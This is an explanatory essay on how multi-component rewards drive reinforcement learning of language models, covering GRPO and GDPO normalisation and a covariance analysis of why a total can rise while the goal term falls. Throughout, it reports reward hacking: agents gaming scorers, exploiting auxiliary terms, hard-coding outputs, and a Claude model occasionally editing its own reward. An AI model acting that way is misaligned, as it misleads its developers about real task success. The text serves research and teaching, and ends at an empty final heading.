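# Total reward and its components: telling intended from unintended causes of a rising reward

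## What a reward is made of and what a rising total can mean

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score usually reaches the algorithm as one number, which is usually the sum of scores for several things the designers chose to reward. A rising total during training often means that the system is getting better at its task, and people tend to read it that way, but it is hard to tell when that conclusion is wrong.

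The best-known case where that conclusion fails comes from a boat-racing game, CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent (a system that takes actions, here steering a boat) trained to play it. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game gave points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect racing ability well enough to use the game in an internal benchmark. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way, yet its score averaged 20 percent above that of human players, so anyone who saw only the score would have thought it raced better than they did.

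### Policy, rollout, reward, return

The system's rule for choosing what to do next is its policy. A policy gives probabilities: in this position, steer left seven times out of ten. One complete attempt at a task, such as one race, is a rollout. Rewards arrive during the rollout, and their sum is the return:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last. (Textbooks often shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that early reward counts for more.) In CoastRunners every target is a small reward and the return is the final game score. Nothing in G records where the boat was when it earned the points. The training algorithm, or optimiser, runs many rollouts and shifts the policy's probabilities towards the choices that went with higher returns.

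*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, applies the same vocabulary to language models. The model is the policy, each action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the rollout is the whole response. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, when a checker scores the finished text. Developers commonly leave out the discount, so the return is that final score, and "reward" and "return" mean the same thing.

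### The weighted sum

That final score is often a total:

R = w₁·C₁ + w₂·C₂ + … + wₙ·Cₙ

Each C is a component, a quantity that the training code computes separately, and each w is a weight that sets how much one unit of the component adds to the total. Normally one component, called the goal term, is meant to measure whether the system did the task. The others are auxiliary terms, which designers add to help learning or to shape behaviour. Yang and colleagues report that fixed weighted sums are the usual way to balance several objectives in language-model training.

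Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training runs on a small budget, gives a concrete one. The system is a language model that answers questions with the help of a search tool, and its reward is

R = 1.00·F1 + w_g·grounding − w_c·cost − w_r·redundancy − w_a·invalid actions

F1, the goal term, measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The grounding term rewards answers whose words appear in the passages the search returned. The other three terms penalize the number of tool calls, near-duplicate queries and malformed calls, so R can also rise when the model does less of any of these.

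Verma first rewarded only correct answers, and the run stalled. The model kept answering from memory when it should have searched, and a score on the final answer didn't show when to search or how to fix a weak query.

The problem is worse when success almost never happens. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game in which winning is easy to detect and so rare that a reward for winning alone teaches nothing. Researchers therefore train on the game score, which pays for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. (In a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents settled on the early levels and killed monsters there.)

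Designers also add terms to a reward for safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the paper points out that the robot could damage many other things.

Format terms keep the output in a shape that other programs can read. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of training a trillion-parameter model, a loose rule about the tags around the model's reasoning let responses grow rapidly while the reward stayed flat. A stricter rule, which also required the response to end properly, stopped the padding. Cost terms, like Verma's penalty for tool calls, exist because searches and long outputs take time and money. Each of these terms has a sensible purpose, but Yang and colleagues warn that each also gives the policy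 one more thing to exploit.

### Four causes of a rise

A rising total can mean that the policy is doing the task better, which is the hoped-for explanation. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports a convincing case, in which models were trained to produce code that a computer can prove correct. On one task, repairing the annotations that such proofs rely on, the success rate on problems kept out of training rose from 3.1% before training to 68.8% at the end. Because the policy almost never succeeded completely at first, all of the early signal came from partial credit for individual steps of the proof, an auxiliary term that worked as its designers intended. The held-out sets were small (58 to 129 problems), but a gain of more than 65 points is far larger than the noise expected from sets of that size.

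A total can also rise because the policy collects an auxiliary term instead of doing the task. In a single run of Verma's search agent, the training score and accuracy diverged. Around step 500, the agent matched the reference answer exactly on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, exact matches had fallen to 19.9%, while the training score was about 0.50 and grounding was about 88%. Verma attributes this to the auxiliary terms, which rewarded the policy whether or not its answer was right. The text describes a policy that learned to search a lot, but the accompanying timeline lists about one query at step 1,000, which suggests that the reward came more from grounded-looking answers and avoided penalties than from frequent searching.

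Games provide simpler examples. In a StarCraft II benchmark that Dharna and colleagues describe, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again instead of destroying the units. In Pokémon Red, a reward for seeing new screens was meant to encourage exploration. The agent got stuck in the first town beside animated flowers and water, because the moving pixels kept making the screen count as new. Raising the threshold for counting a screen as new fixed the problem.

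In other cases the goal term itself goes wrong because the policy games the measurement. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which the reward had no auxiliary term, and people watched a simulated robot claw on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the judges' only viewpoint.

Automatic checkers also miss some errors. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to translate planning problems from English into a formal language for a solver. The solver can confirm that the formal problem has a solution, but not that it matches the English text, so a policy can earn reward by weakening the goal or dropping a constraint. Their method was designed to limit this, but 70.8% of test problems still counted as solved, while 66.3% counted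 as solved faithfully.

A milder trick is to hedge. *Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a policy can pass more checks by writing longer responses that list more candidate answers. In the paper's run, the reward rose from 0.4–0.5 to 0.65–0.75 while response length stayed about the same. This is decent evidence that the policy wasn't using this trick, but little evidence about whether it was using others.

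*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) distinguishes the verifier reward, which is the average score from the imperfect checker used in training, from the oracle reward, which is the average score from a correct checker. In the worst runs, the policy learns to produce outputs that the imperfect checker wrongly accepts, and the oracle reward eventually falls.

Finally, the total can change because the tasks or the scoring changed while the policy did not. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) compares training methods that give the model hints from a teacher and vary the amount of help during training. More help makes the problems easier and raises the reward, so the training curve partly reflects the hint schedule. To compare the methods fairly, the paper uses validation problems without hints.

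Changing the weights during training can also move the total when the policy stays the same. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) lowers the weight on format from 3 to 2 during training and raises the weight on correctness from 2 to 3, and its code divides the weighted sum by three. If a frozen policy gets the format right 90% of the time and averages 0.5 on correctness, its total drops by about 0.13 over the schedule. If the two figures are swapped, the total rises by the same amount. Such a schedule can therefore hide real progress just as easily as it can create the appearance of progress.

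Verma's agent had a related episode. Raising the cap on turns per question to four lifted accuracy on questions that need several searches by about 15 percentage points, which Verma puts down to the model finally having room to do what it already could. (The run did continue training after the change, so a little learning may be mixed in.)

Accounts differ on whether the boat exploited an auxiliary term or the goal term of its reward. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, an auxiliary term that rewards steps on the way to a goal. Yang and colleagues say that the agent also earned reward for winning. OpenAI's own post mentions no separate reward for finishing. On that account, the game score was the whole reward and stood in for the goal, so the agent gamed the goal term. The circling looks the same either way, but the fix is different, because the designers could delete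 the targets and still have a reward for racing if the targets were an auxiliary term, but would have no reward left if they were the goal term.

### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking is raising the reward in a way that does not serve the true objective, or that harms it. The true objective is what the designers want, which the goal term measures imperfectly. Collecting an auxiliary term instead of doing the task is one form of reward hacking, and gaming the goal term is another. Amodei and colleagues gave an early definition and the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. Reward hacking does not imply a wish to cheat, because the optimiser reinforces whatever behaviour scored well, including closing the eyes.

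Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) use a narrower definition in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They count a policy change as reward hacking only if it raises the training return and lowers the intended return. This test is clear, but it misses any exploit that raises the training return while leaving the intended return unchanged.

Goodhart's law is the usual summary of why this keeps happening: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. Amodei and colleagues illustrate it with their cleaning robot. The amount of bleach the robot uses is ordinarily a fair guide to how much it has cleaned, but if the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. So a proxy (a measurable stand-in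 for the true objective) can track the objective very well before training and stop tracking it during training, although some proxies meet formal conditions that rule this out.

### What counts as the intended reason

The total reward rose for the intended reason, better performance on the task, if it would not have risen had real task success stayed the same. If it would have risen anyway, something else produced at least part of the rise. Real task success has to mean success on the same tasks under the same conditions. Otherwise, the effect of a higher turn limit or an easier batch of problems would be mistaken for learning.

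Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a case that comes close to running this experiment, though the thing under optimisation was a prompt and not a model's weights. One revision of the prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, by adopting the judge's favourite vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was the actual job, did not change. Success stayed put and the score went up anyway. (Under the stricter definition of reward hacking this would not count, since nothing got worse.)

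Most real rises in total reward have a mixture of causes. Suppose a made-up reward pays 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct format. During training, correctness goes from 30% to 35% and correct format from 40% to 90%, so the average total rises by 0.15, from 0.38 to 0.53. If correctness had stayed at 30%, the total would still have reached 0.48, so two-thirds of the rise comes from better formatting. It therefore makes more sense to ask what proportion of the rise comes from more correct answers than to ask whether the rise is real, which has no yes-or-no answer here.

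Zhang and colleagues write down almost the same quantity. For a small change to the policy, they define the gain "not explained by correctness" as

Δ_hack ≈ ΔJ − a·ΔC

where ΔJ is the change in expected reward, ΔC the change in expected correctness, and a a positive number that converts correctness into reward. In the made-up example a is 1 and the formula gives 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. They use it in a proof about model architecture, where nobody has to measure anything. In a live training run, someone has to choose a, and has to know C, which is exactly what the goal term may be getting wrong. That is the case for a held-out measure: a measure of the true objective that never serves as reward.

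Failing the counterfactual test also doesn't always mean reward hacking. In the example, the designers asked for better formatting and got it. Even the goal term can rise harmlessly by itself. If a checker wrongly rejects some correct answers, a policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejections, and the score improves even though the answers were already correct.

An auxiliary term can also rise alongside the goal because it is helping. *R2-Write* (2026), on training a model for open-ended writing, reports that a reward for the reasoning process and a reward for the final answer climbed together over 400 steps. The responses also got shorter, while those of a comparison model without the same preparation got longer. This is roughly the pattern to expect from a useful auxiliary term. It isn't proof, because the optimiser was pushing up both rewards, and a policy that had learned to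 exploit both scorers would produce much the same curves.

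## What the training algorithm does with the sum

Suppose the model answers one question four times under the made-up reward from before, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for correct format. One answer is right and well formatted, one is right but badly formatted, one is wrong but well formatted, and one is wrong and badly formatted. Their weighted totals are 1.2, 1.0, 0.2 and 0. The optimiser then uses only these four totals.

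It compares each total with a baseline, in this case the group's average of 0.6. The difference is the advantage:

+0.6, +0.4, −0.4, −0.6

The optimiser adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to make this answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The adjustment is larger when the advantage is further from zero. Training therefore makes the second answer more likely, bad formatting included, because the reward for being correct was larger than the formatting penalty.

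The push also applies to the whole response. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method most of this section is about, every token of a response scored at the end gets the same advantage. A careful argument and a neat closing tag in the same response therefore get the same push. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, describe the same thing in models that fill in many tokens at once, and note that one shared number doesn't identify which steps earned the reward.

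### The gradient of a sum

For each rollout o, the optimiser computes ∇log π(o), the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the rollout's log-probability fastest. It multiplies this direction by the advantage and averages over rollouts. On average, leaving the baseline aside for a moment, the result is the gradient of the expected total reward J:

∇J = E[R · ∇log π(o)]

Here E means the average over rollouts that the policy produces. Now write R as the weighted sum of its components. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

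∇J = w₁·E[C₁ · ∇log π(o)] + … + wₙ·E[Cₙ · ∇log π(o)]

Each term on the right is a weight times the gradient that the optimiser would follow if that component were the only reward. Subtracting a baseline preserves this split, because the average total is the weighted sum of the average components. In the example, the first answer's +0.6 consists of +0.5 for correctness and +0.1 for format, and the second answer's +0.4 consists of +0.5 for correctness and −0.1 for format.

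All the terms have the same form, so only the size of the weights reflects the designers' knowledge that C₁ is the goal and C₂ is there to help. Opposing gradients also cancel, so a small update can mean either that the policy has little left to learn or that two components have large gradients in opposite directions.

Rollouts with the same total therefore get the same advantage, whatever mix of components produced it. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for rewards on a continuous scale. They train image-captioning models, scoring each caption for accuracy, coverage and quality of language. In one of their illustrations, one rollout scores 0.20 and 0.85 on two components and another scores 0.82 and 0.18. The totals are 1.05 and 1.00, so the optimiser treats the two rollouts as almost the same, although their component scores are nearly opposite.

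A weight sets an exchange rate between reward components. If five units of formatting are worth one correct answer, the optimiser should be indifferent between them. That indifference would be what the designers wanted if they had chosen the weights by asking which trades they would accept. But people often add an auxiliary term because training stalled without it, as Verma did with the search agent, and then pick a weight that lets training progress. A weight chosen for that reason is weak evidence of how much correctness anyone would give up for better formatting.

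### Group-relative policy optimisation

The method from *DeepSeekMath* is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains a second network to estimate the baseline, which takes a lot of memory and computing. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of G responses to the same question and uses their average as the baseline, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

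Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question. The method also limits how far the policy moves by capping the effect of any single update and penalizing drift from a reference model. PPO usually includes this drift penalty as a component of the total reward, while GRPO applies it separately.

Dividing by the standard deviation affects which questions the policy learns from. When answers are marked right or wrong, the standard deviation is largest when half the answers in the group are right and zero when all of them get the same mark. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that three popular methods differ in what they do with this number. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO skips the division, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero.

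With several components, the division can also undo the weights. If all four answers to a question are wrong and two are well formatted, the totals are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +0.87 for the formatted answers and −0.87 for the others. If all four are well formatted and two are correct, the totals are 1.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the advantages are again +0.87 and −0.87. Format has a fifth of the weight of correctness, but when only format varies, GRPO reinforces it just as strongly as it reinforces correctness when only correctness varies.

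### Normalising each component first

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, object to GRPO on related grounds. Their simplest example has two rollouts per group and two components, each worth 0 or 1. The better rollout earns one component in the first group, for totals of 0 and 1, and both components in the second, for totals of 0 and 2. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, −0.7071 and +0.7071. Liu and colleagues think the policy should learn more from the second group, since its better rollout earned both components.

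Leaving out the division would fix this example, because the advantages become ±0.5 and ±1. Their own proposal is to normalise each component within the group before adding them up:

Aᵢ = w₁ · (C₁ᵢ − mean(C₁)) / std(C₁) + … + wₙ · (Cₙᵢ − mean(Cₙ)) / std(Cₙ)

A last step rescales these sums across the whole training batch, so that adding components doesn't make the updates larger. The method is called group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO). In the example, a rollout that wins on one component now gets +0.7071 and one that wins on both gets +1.4142.

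The central idea, normalising each component before adding, had already appeared in September 2025 in *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025), but there it was meant for components that vary by different amounts. If two unrelated components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the paper's formula gives them correlations of about 0.20 and 0.98 with the GRPO advantage, so the first has little effect on training. Normalising them separately makes both correlations 0.71.

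The paper tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a small Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In the paper's sample output, the model wrote a simplified English sentence instead of a Japanese one and scored 0.99 for readability. An AI judge that played no part in the reward preferred the GRPO model to the untrained one only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with separate normalisation.

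Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model must pick the right software function and fill in its arguments. Each response earned between −3 and 3 points for correctness and 0 or 1 for format. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, for 100 steps with four rollouts per question. The table gives averages over five runs on a public benchmark, the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

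| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | none | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better at both sizes, though at 3B the gain in format was only 0.6 points. The most surprising result came from GRPO without the division, which learned to choose tools about as well as ordinary GRPO but never produced the required format. This is probably because, without the division, groups that differ in correctness (a six-point range) produce much larger updates than groups that differ only in format (one point). The total could still rise a long way during such a run, and a reader couldn't tell from it that one of its two components had stayed at zero.

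Other groups have found less of an advantage for GDPO. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, trained the same two models on the same kind of task and tested them on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO scored higher than GRPO at 1.5B (33.82% vs. 32.55%) but lower at 3B (35.58% vs. 36.27%). Liu and colleagues also report gains in mathematics, where they rewarded both correctness and short answers. Overall, GDPO looks like a modest improvement that doesn't appear in every setting.

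### Where separate normalisation still hides a trade

GDPO has a problem that matters more here than its average score. Liu and colleagues give a second example with three rollouts. The first component pays (1, 1, 0) and the second pays (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1 and GRPO gives all three rollouts an advantage of zero. They say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here and so preserve the difference. At equal weights it doesn't. Their own formula gives

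- first component: +0.58, +0.58, −1.15
- second component: −0.58, −0.58, +1.15

and the sum is zero for every rollout. The later rescaling across the batch can't bring the difference back, because it treats all three rollouts alike.

Two yes-or-no components with equal weights cancel whenever every rollout earns exactly one of them, however many rollouts there are. If the components are correctness and format, some answers are right but badly formatted and the rest are wrong but well formatted. Neither GRPO nor GDPO will prefer the right answers, so a policy can swap correctness for format without being corrected by the optimiser.

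Unequal weights break the tie, and they have a larger effect under GRPO than under GDPO. If correctness has a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.9, the totals become 1, 1 and 0.9. GRPO scales up this small gap, giving advantages of +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15. GDPO's advantages are a tenth as large before the rescaling. So in the case Liu and colleagues chose to show GDPO's benefit, slightly lowering the weight on format is enough, and this works better under GRPO, the older method.

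GDPO gives different advantages to some rollouts with equal totals. Suppose one rollout of four is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the last earns nothing. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the first three the same advantage. GDPO gives +0.63 to the correct one and +0.37 to each of the well-formatted ones. The designers would want this ordering, but it occurs only because correctness varies less than formatting within this group. GDPO divides each component by its standard deviation, which gives more weight to components that vary less. If the two labels were swapped, the wrong but well-formatted answer would get the higher advantage, by the same margin.

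GDPO still computes a weighted sum, with weights w/std that change from question to question. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly criticizes GDPO for combining the rewards before the update, which amounts to implicit weighting. Ye and colleagues are right that GDPO distinguishes mixes of rewards that GRPO treats as equal, but within any one group it treats other mixes as equal.

Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. He et al. give an example with four rollouts in which one component is almost constant, varying by only 0.05 either way, while the other shows real differences. GDPO inflates the 0.05 variation to ±1.41. The one rollout that did well on the other component gets +1.73 for it but −1.41 on the near-constant one. Its total is therefore lower than that of a rollout that did better only by a chance 0.05. This is likely to happen late in training,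 when the policy has mastered an easy component and the remaining variation in that component is mostly chance. He et al. respond by giving less weight to components that vary little relative to their average.

Overlapping components cause another distortion. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that under GDPO, positively correlated rewards strengthen each other's link with the final advantage. If two of three components measure nearly the same thing, the optimiser in effect counts it twice, even though the components are on the same scale.

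### A later variant and a failed run

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the numerator of the GRPO fraction but changes the denominator, which is the standard deviation of the total reward. That standard deviation depends on how much each component varies and how the components vary together, so a component on a large scale can dominate it. In the paper's example, one of three rewards accounts for about 91% of the variance term under the square root. CorrGRPO replaces that variance term with the sum of the correlations between components, which don't depend on scale.

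The numerator is still the total minus the group's average, so rollouts in the same group with equal totals still get equal advantages. The change affects only each group's weight in the update relative to other groups. Even so, Hu and colleagues got good results on coding. They trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model on a reward with seven components and averaged the share of problems solved over four benchmarks.

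| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO and GRPO score within 0.2 points of each other at the three smaller sizes. CorrGRPO scores highest at every size, although it separates the reward components no better than GRPO does. This suggests that GRPO's performance on this task wasn't limited by its assigning the same advantage to different mixes of components. The strength of the update on each question seems to have mattered more. A better final score is therefore weak evidence that an optimiser separates the goal term from the others.

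Verma tried normalising the five components of the search agent's reward separately within each group and then combining them. This method, "Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization", is Verma's own variant, though it has the same initials as GDPO. Verma gave up after four versions, none of which beat an earlier run that used a single total and tied the auxiliary terms to correctness.

Verma blames correlation between the components. An agent that searches well also tends to have better-grounded answers and higher costs, and Verma argues that normalising such components separately produces contradictory updates that partly cancel. This seems backwards for F1 and grounding, since components that rise together reinforce each other. It makes more sense for cost, which enters the reward as a penalty. Good searching raises F1 and lowers the cost term, and normalising can make a small penalty nearly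 as large as the F1 term. Verma's notes also offer a simpler diagnosis, that the F1 signal was diluted. One would expect this when a goal term that used to dominate the total becomes one of five terms on the same scale.

There is too little evidence to choose between these explanations. Verma has no measured scores for the first two versions. The third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. The runs show that separate normalisation isn't a safe default, but not that correlation was the reason.

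### Whether the trained policy wants reward

Strictly, "trying to maximise the total" describes the optimiser rather than the policy. Reward enters the update as a number that multiplies a gradient, and it is normally not part of the policy's input. The policy receives a question and produces an answer. When training ends, the optimiser stops running and the policy continues to work without any reward. So a policy can be very good at collecting reward without representing reward, let alone desiring it. For example, the boat that circled in the lagoon needed only a tendency to steer towards the targets.

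People use "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour. In the first, a model finds an unintended way to pass the tests, such as writing the expected outputs straight into its code. In the second, it tampers with the reward itself, such as by rewriting the program that scores it. Nearly all the reward hacking observed in language models is of the first kind, which doesn't require the model to have reward as its goal.

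The opposing view is that training could still produce a policy that pursues reward as a goal. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about reward and about AI systems that seek it. If the model sometimes reasons about what the scorer rewards, and this helps it score well, the optimiser will strengthen that reasoning along with everything else in the rollout. The model might also pick up from that text the idea that advanced AI systems seek reward, and act accordingly.

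Experiments haven't settled the question. Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward. It did so in well under one percent of trials, which is evidence against a strong general drive for reward, though the rate wasn't zero. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either, because "this should get a higher reward" may just be a loose way of saying that an answer is better.

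A cleaner test would make the policy choose between finishing the task for no reward and collecting the reward without finishing the task. Ordinary training rarely includes such a choice. As long as doing the task and earning the reward coincide, a policy that optimizes for correct answers and one that optimizes for reward produce the same rollouts and get the same updates. We therefore can't use the total to distinguish them, just as we can't use it to distinguish two mixes of components with the same sum.

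## Why an auxiliary term can take over the learning

A policy can drift from doing its task to collecting an auxiliary term even when the goal term measures the task perfectly and has a positive weight. The goal term then falls while the total reward rises. A short calculation shows when this happens and how fast each component changes.

### The covariance relation

For a given question, each output o that the policy might give has a probability p(o) and a total reward R(o). Suppose one training step multiplies every probability by exp(ηR(o)), where η is a small positive step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

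*No Free Lunch* (2025), a paper on training language models without outside feedback, derives this rule for an idealised policy that has a separate adjustable number for every output. The optimiser in that derivation uses a variant of gradient ascent called natural policy gradient. (The paper's formula has the advantage in place of R. The result is the same, because subtracting one baseline from every reward cancels out in the rescaling.)

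When η is small, exp(ηR) is close to 1 + ηR, and the new probability of an output is about

p(o) · [1 + η·(R(o) − mean(R))]

Here R(o) − mean(R) is the output's advantage. To find what happens to the average of a component Cᵢ, multiply each output's change in probability by its value of Cᵢ and add up the results. The sum is η times the covariance of Cᵢ and R, which is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Per unit of η,

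rate of change of mean(Cᵢ) = Cov(Cᵢ, R) = w₁·Cov(Cᵢ, C₁) + … + wₙ·Cov(Cᵢ, Cₙ)

One term in this sum is wᵢ·Var(Cᵢ), the component's own variance times its weight. That is the push a component gets from its own reward. The remaining terms are pushes from the other components, and they can be negative. For the total, the same calculation gives

rate of change of mean(R) = Cov(R, R) = Var(R)

Because a variance is never negative, the total reward rises as long as some outputs score better than others, but the goal term is not guaranteed to rise.

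The working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives the same result for a proxy and a true objective. If the proxy score sets the reweighting, the true value changes at a rate equal to its covariance with that score, so the proxy can rise while the true value falls. Gaikwad reweights the situations a policy meets rather than its outputs, but the algebra is the same. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly derives a covariance between the true reward and the error in a learned reward.

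Biologists know this arithmetic as the Price equation. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) gives the change in a population's average trait as the covariance of the trait with fitness, plus a term for changes in the trait itself. Here the outputs are the population, a component is a trait, and the factor exp(ηR) acts as fitness. A given output keeps the same component scores from one step to the next, so the second term is zero. *The Price equation program* (2018) notes that only the covariance then remains.

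The rule for the total also has a biological counterpart, Fisher's fundamental theorem, under which selection alone can't lower average fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the theorem from the Price equation and notes that average fitness can still fall when mutation is common.

### A goal term that falls while the reward pays for it

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and occurs in 10% of outputs. A block of auxiliary terms is worth 2 points and occurs in 50% of outputs, and no output earns both. The variance of correctness is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and its covariance with the auxiliary block is 0 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.05, which counts double because the block has a weight of 2. The rates are

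- correctness: 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01
- auxiliary block: 2 × 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.45
- total: −0.01 + 2 × 0.45 = 0.89

Correct answers become rarer even though each one earns a point, because the average output scores 1.1 and a correct answer therefore has an advantage of −0.1. *GDEPO* (2026) shows more generally that other reward components can give a correct answer a negative advantage.

The gap also widens over time, because the average keeps rising while a correct answer still earns 1. By the time the step sizes add up to 2, correctness has fallen to 2.6%, the auxiliary block has reached 96%, and the total has risen from 1.1 to about 1.95.

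A rarer auxiliary block makes the pattern harder to spot. The next table starts it at 5% and keeps everything else the same.

| Step sizes so far (sum) | Correct | Auxiliary block | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 18.2% | 24.8% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 17.1% | 63.2% | 1.44 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 87.6% | 1.84 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 95.9% | 1.95 |

Correctness rises while the average output scores less than 1 point. It peaks just below 20% and then falls, but the total reward shows no sign of this change. Anyone who tested this reward in a short run would conclude that the auxiliary block was harmless.

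*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similar case with a video-editing agent trained on an outcome reward plus a process reward for useful intermediate steps. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. 44.1% of its attempts were truncated, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained on the outcome reward alone.

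In the worked example the auxiliary block has the larger weight, but an auxiliary term can take over the learning without a larger weight. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that can try for either an easy auxiliary reward, which it always gets when it tries, or a reward of the same size for a correct answer, which it gets only some of the time. The paper proves that GRPO's average update eventually leads the policy to try for the easy reward every time, wherever it starts.

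In one simulation, the policy initially tries for the correct answer 45% of the time and for the auxiliary reward 5% of the time, and its attempts at the correct answer nearly always succeed. Training first makes those attempts more common, then replaces them with the auxiliary behaviour. The switch takes about 10,000 updates to complete, so the proof is little help in predicting how soon it would happen in a real run.

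Their experiments on language models suggest that it can come quickly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on mathematics with equal rewards for a correct answer and for a response under 200 tokens. By the end of training, the average response was 9 tokens, little more than a guess. The model solved 13.8% of held-out problems within four tries, about the same as before training. When trained with a reward for correctness alone, it solved 48.1%.

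### Where outputs share parameters

The covariance relation assumes that the probability of each output can change independently. In a neural network, the same parameters produce every output, so making one output more likely also changes the probability of others. The relation is therefore only a rough guide to what a network will do.

This limit applies to the analysis in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026), which derives a general formula for how training changes the variety of a model's outputs. The formula includes the overlap between the gradients of every pair of outputs. It reduces to a simple relation between advantage and log-probability only if the gradients of different outputs don't overlap, or if the policy is a plain table of probabilities. Even the general formula is an approximation for small steps.

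The overlap can produce a worse result than the covariance relation predicts. Suppose a checker accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones, and pays 1 for each. Under the relation, the probabilities of both kinds of accepted answer grow by the same factor, so correctness rises along with the reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that with shared parameters the probability of the wrong answers can grow faster, for example when the parameter changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour the wrongly accepted answers even more. If the effect is strong enough, correctness falls while the reward rises, which they observed in a language model.

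The size of these changes also depends on the form of the update. For a policy with one adjustable number for each kind of output in the first example, an ordinary gradient step changes correctness by −0.006 and the auxiliary block by 0.20 per unit of step size, rather than by −0.01 and 0.45, though the signs are the same. An ordinary step scales the update to each number by that output's current probability, so rare outputs change more slowly at first than the relation predicts.

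### A secretly rewarded word

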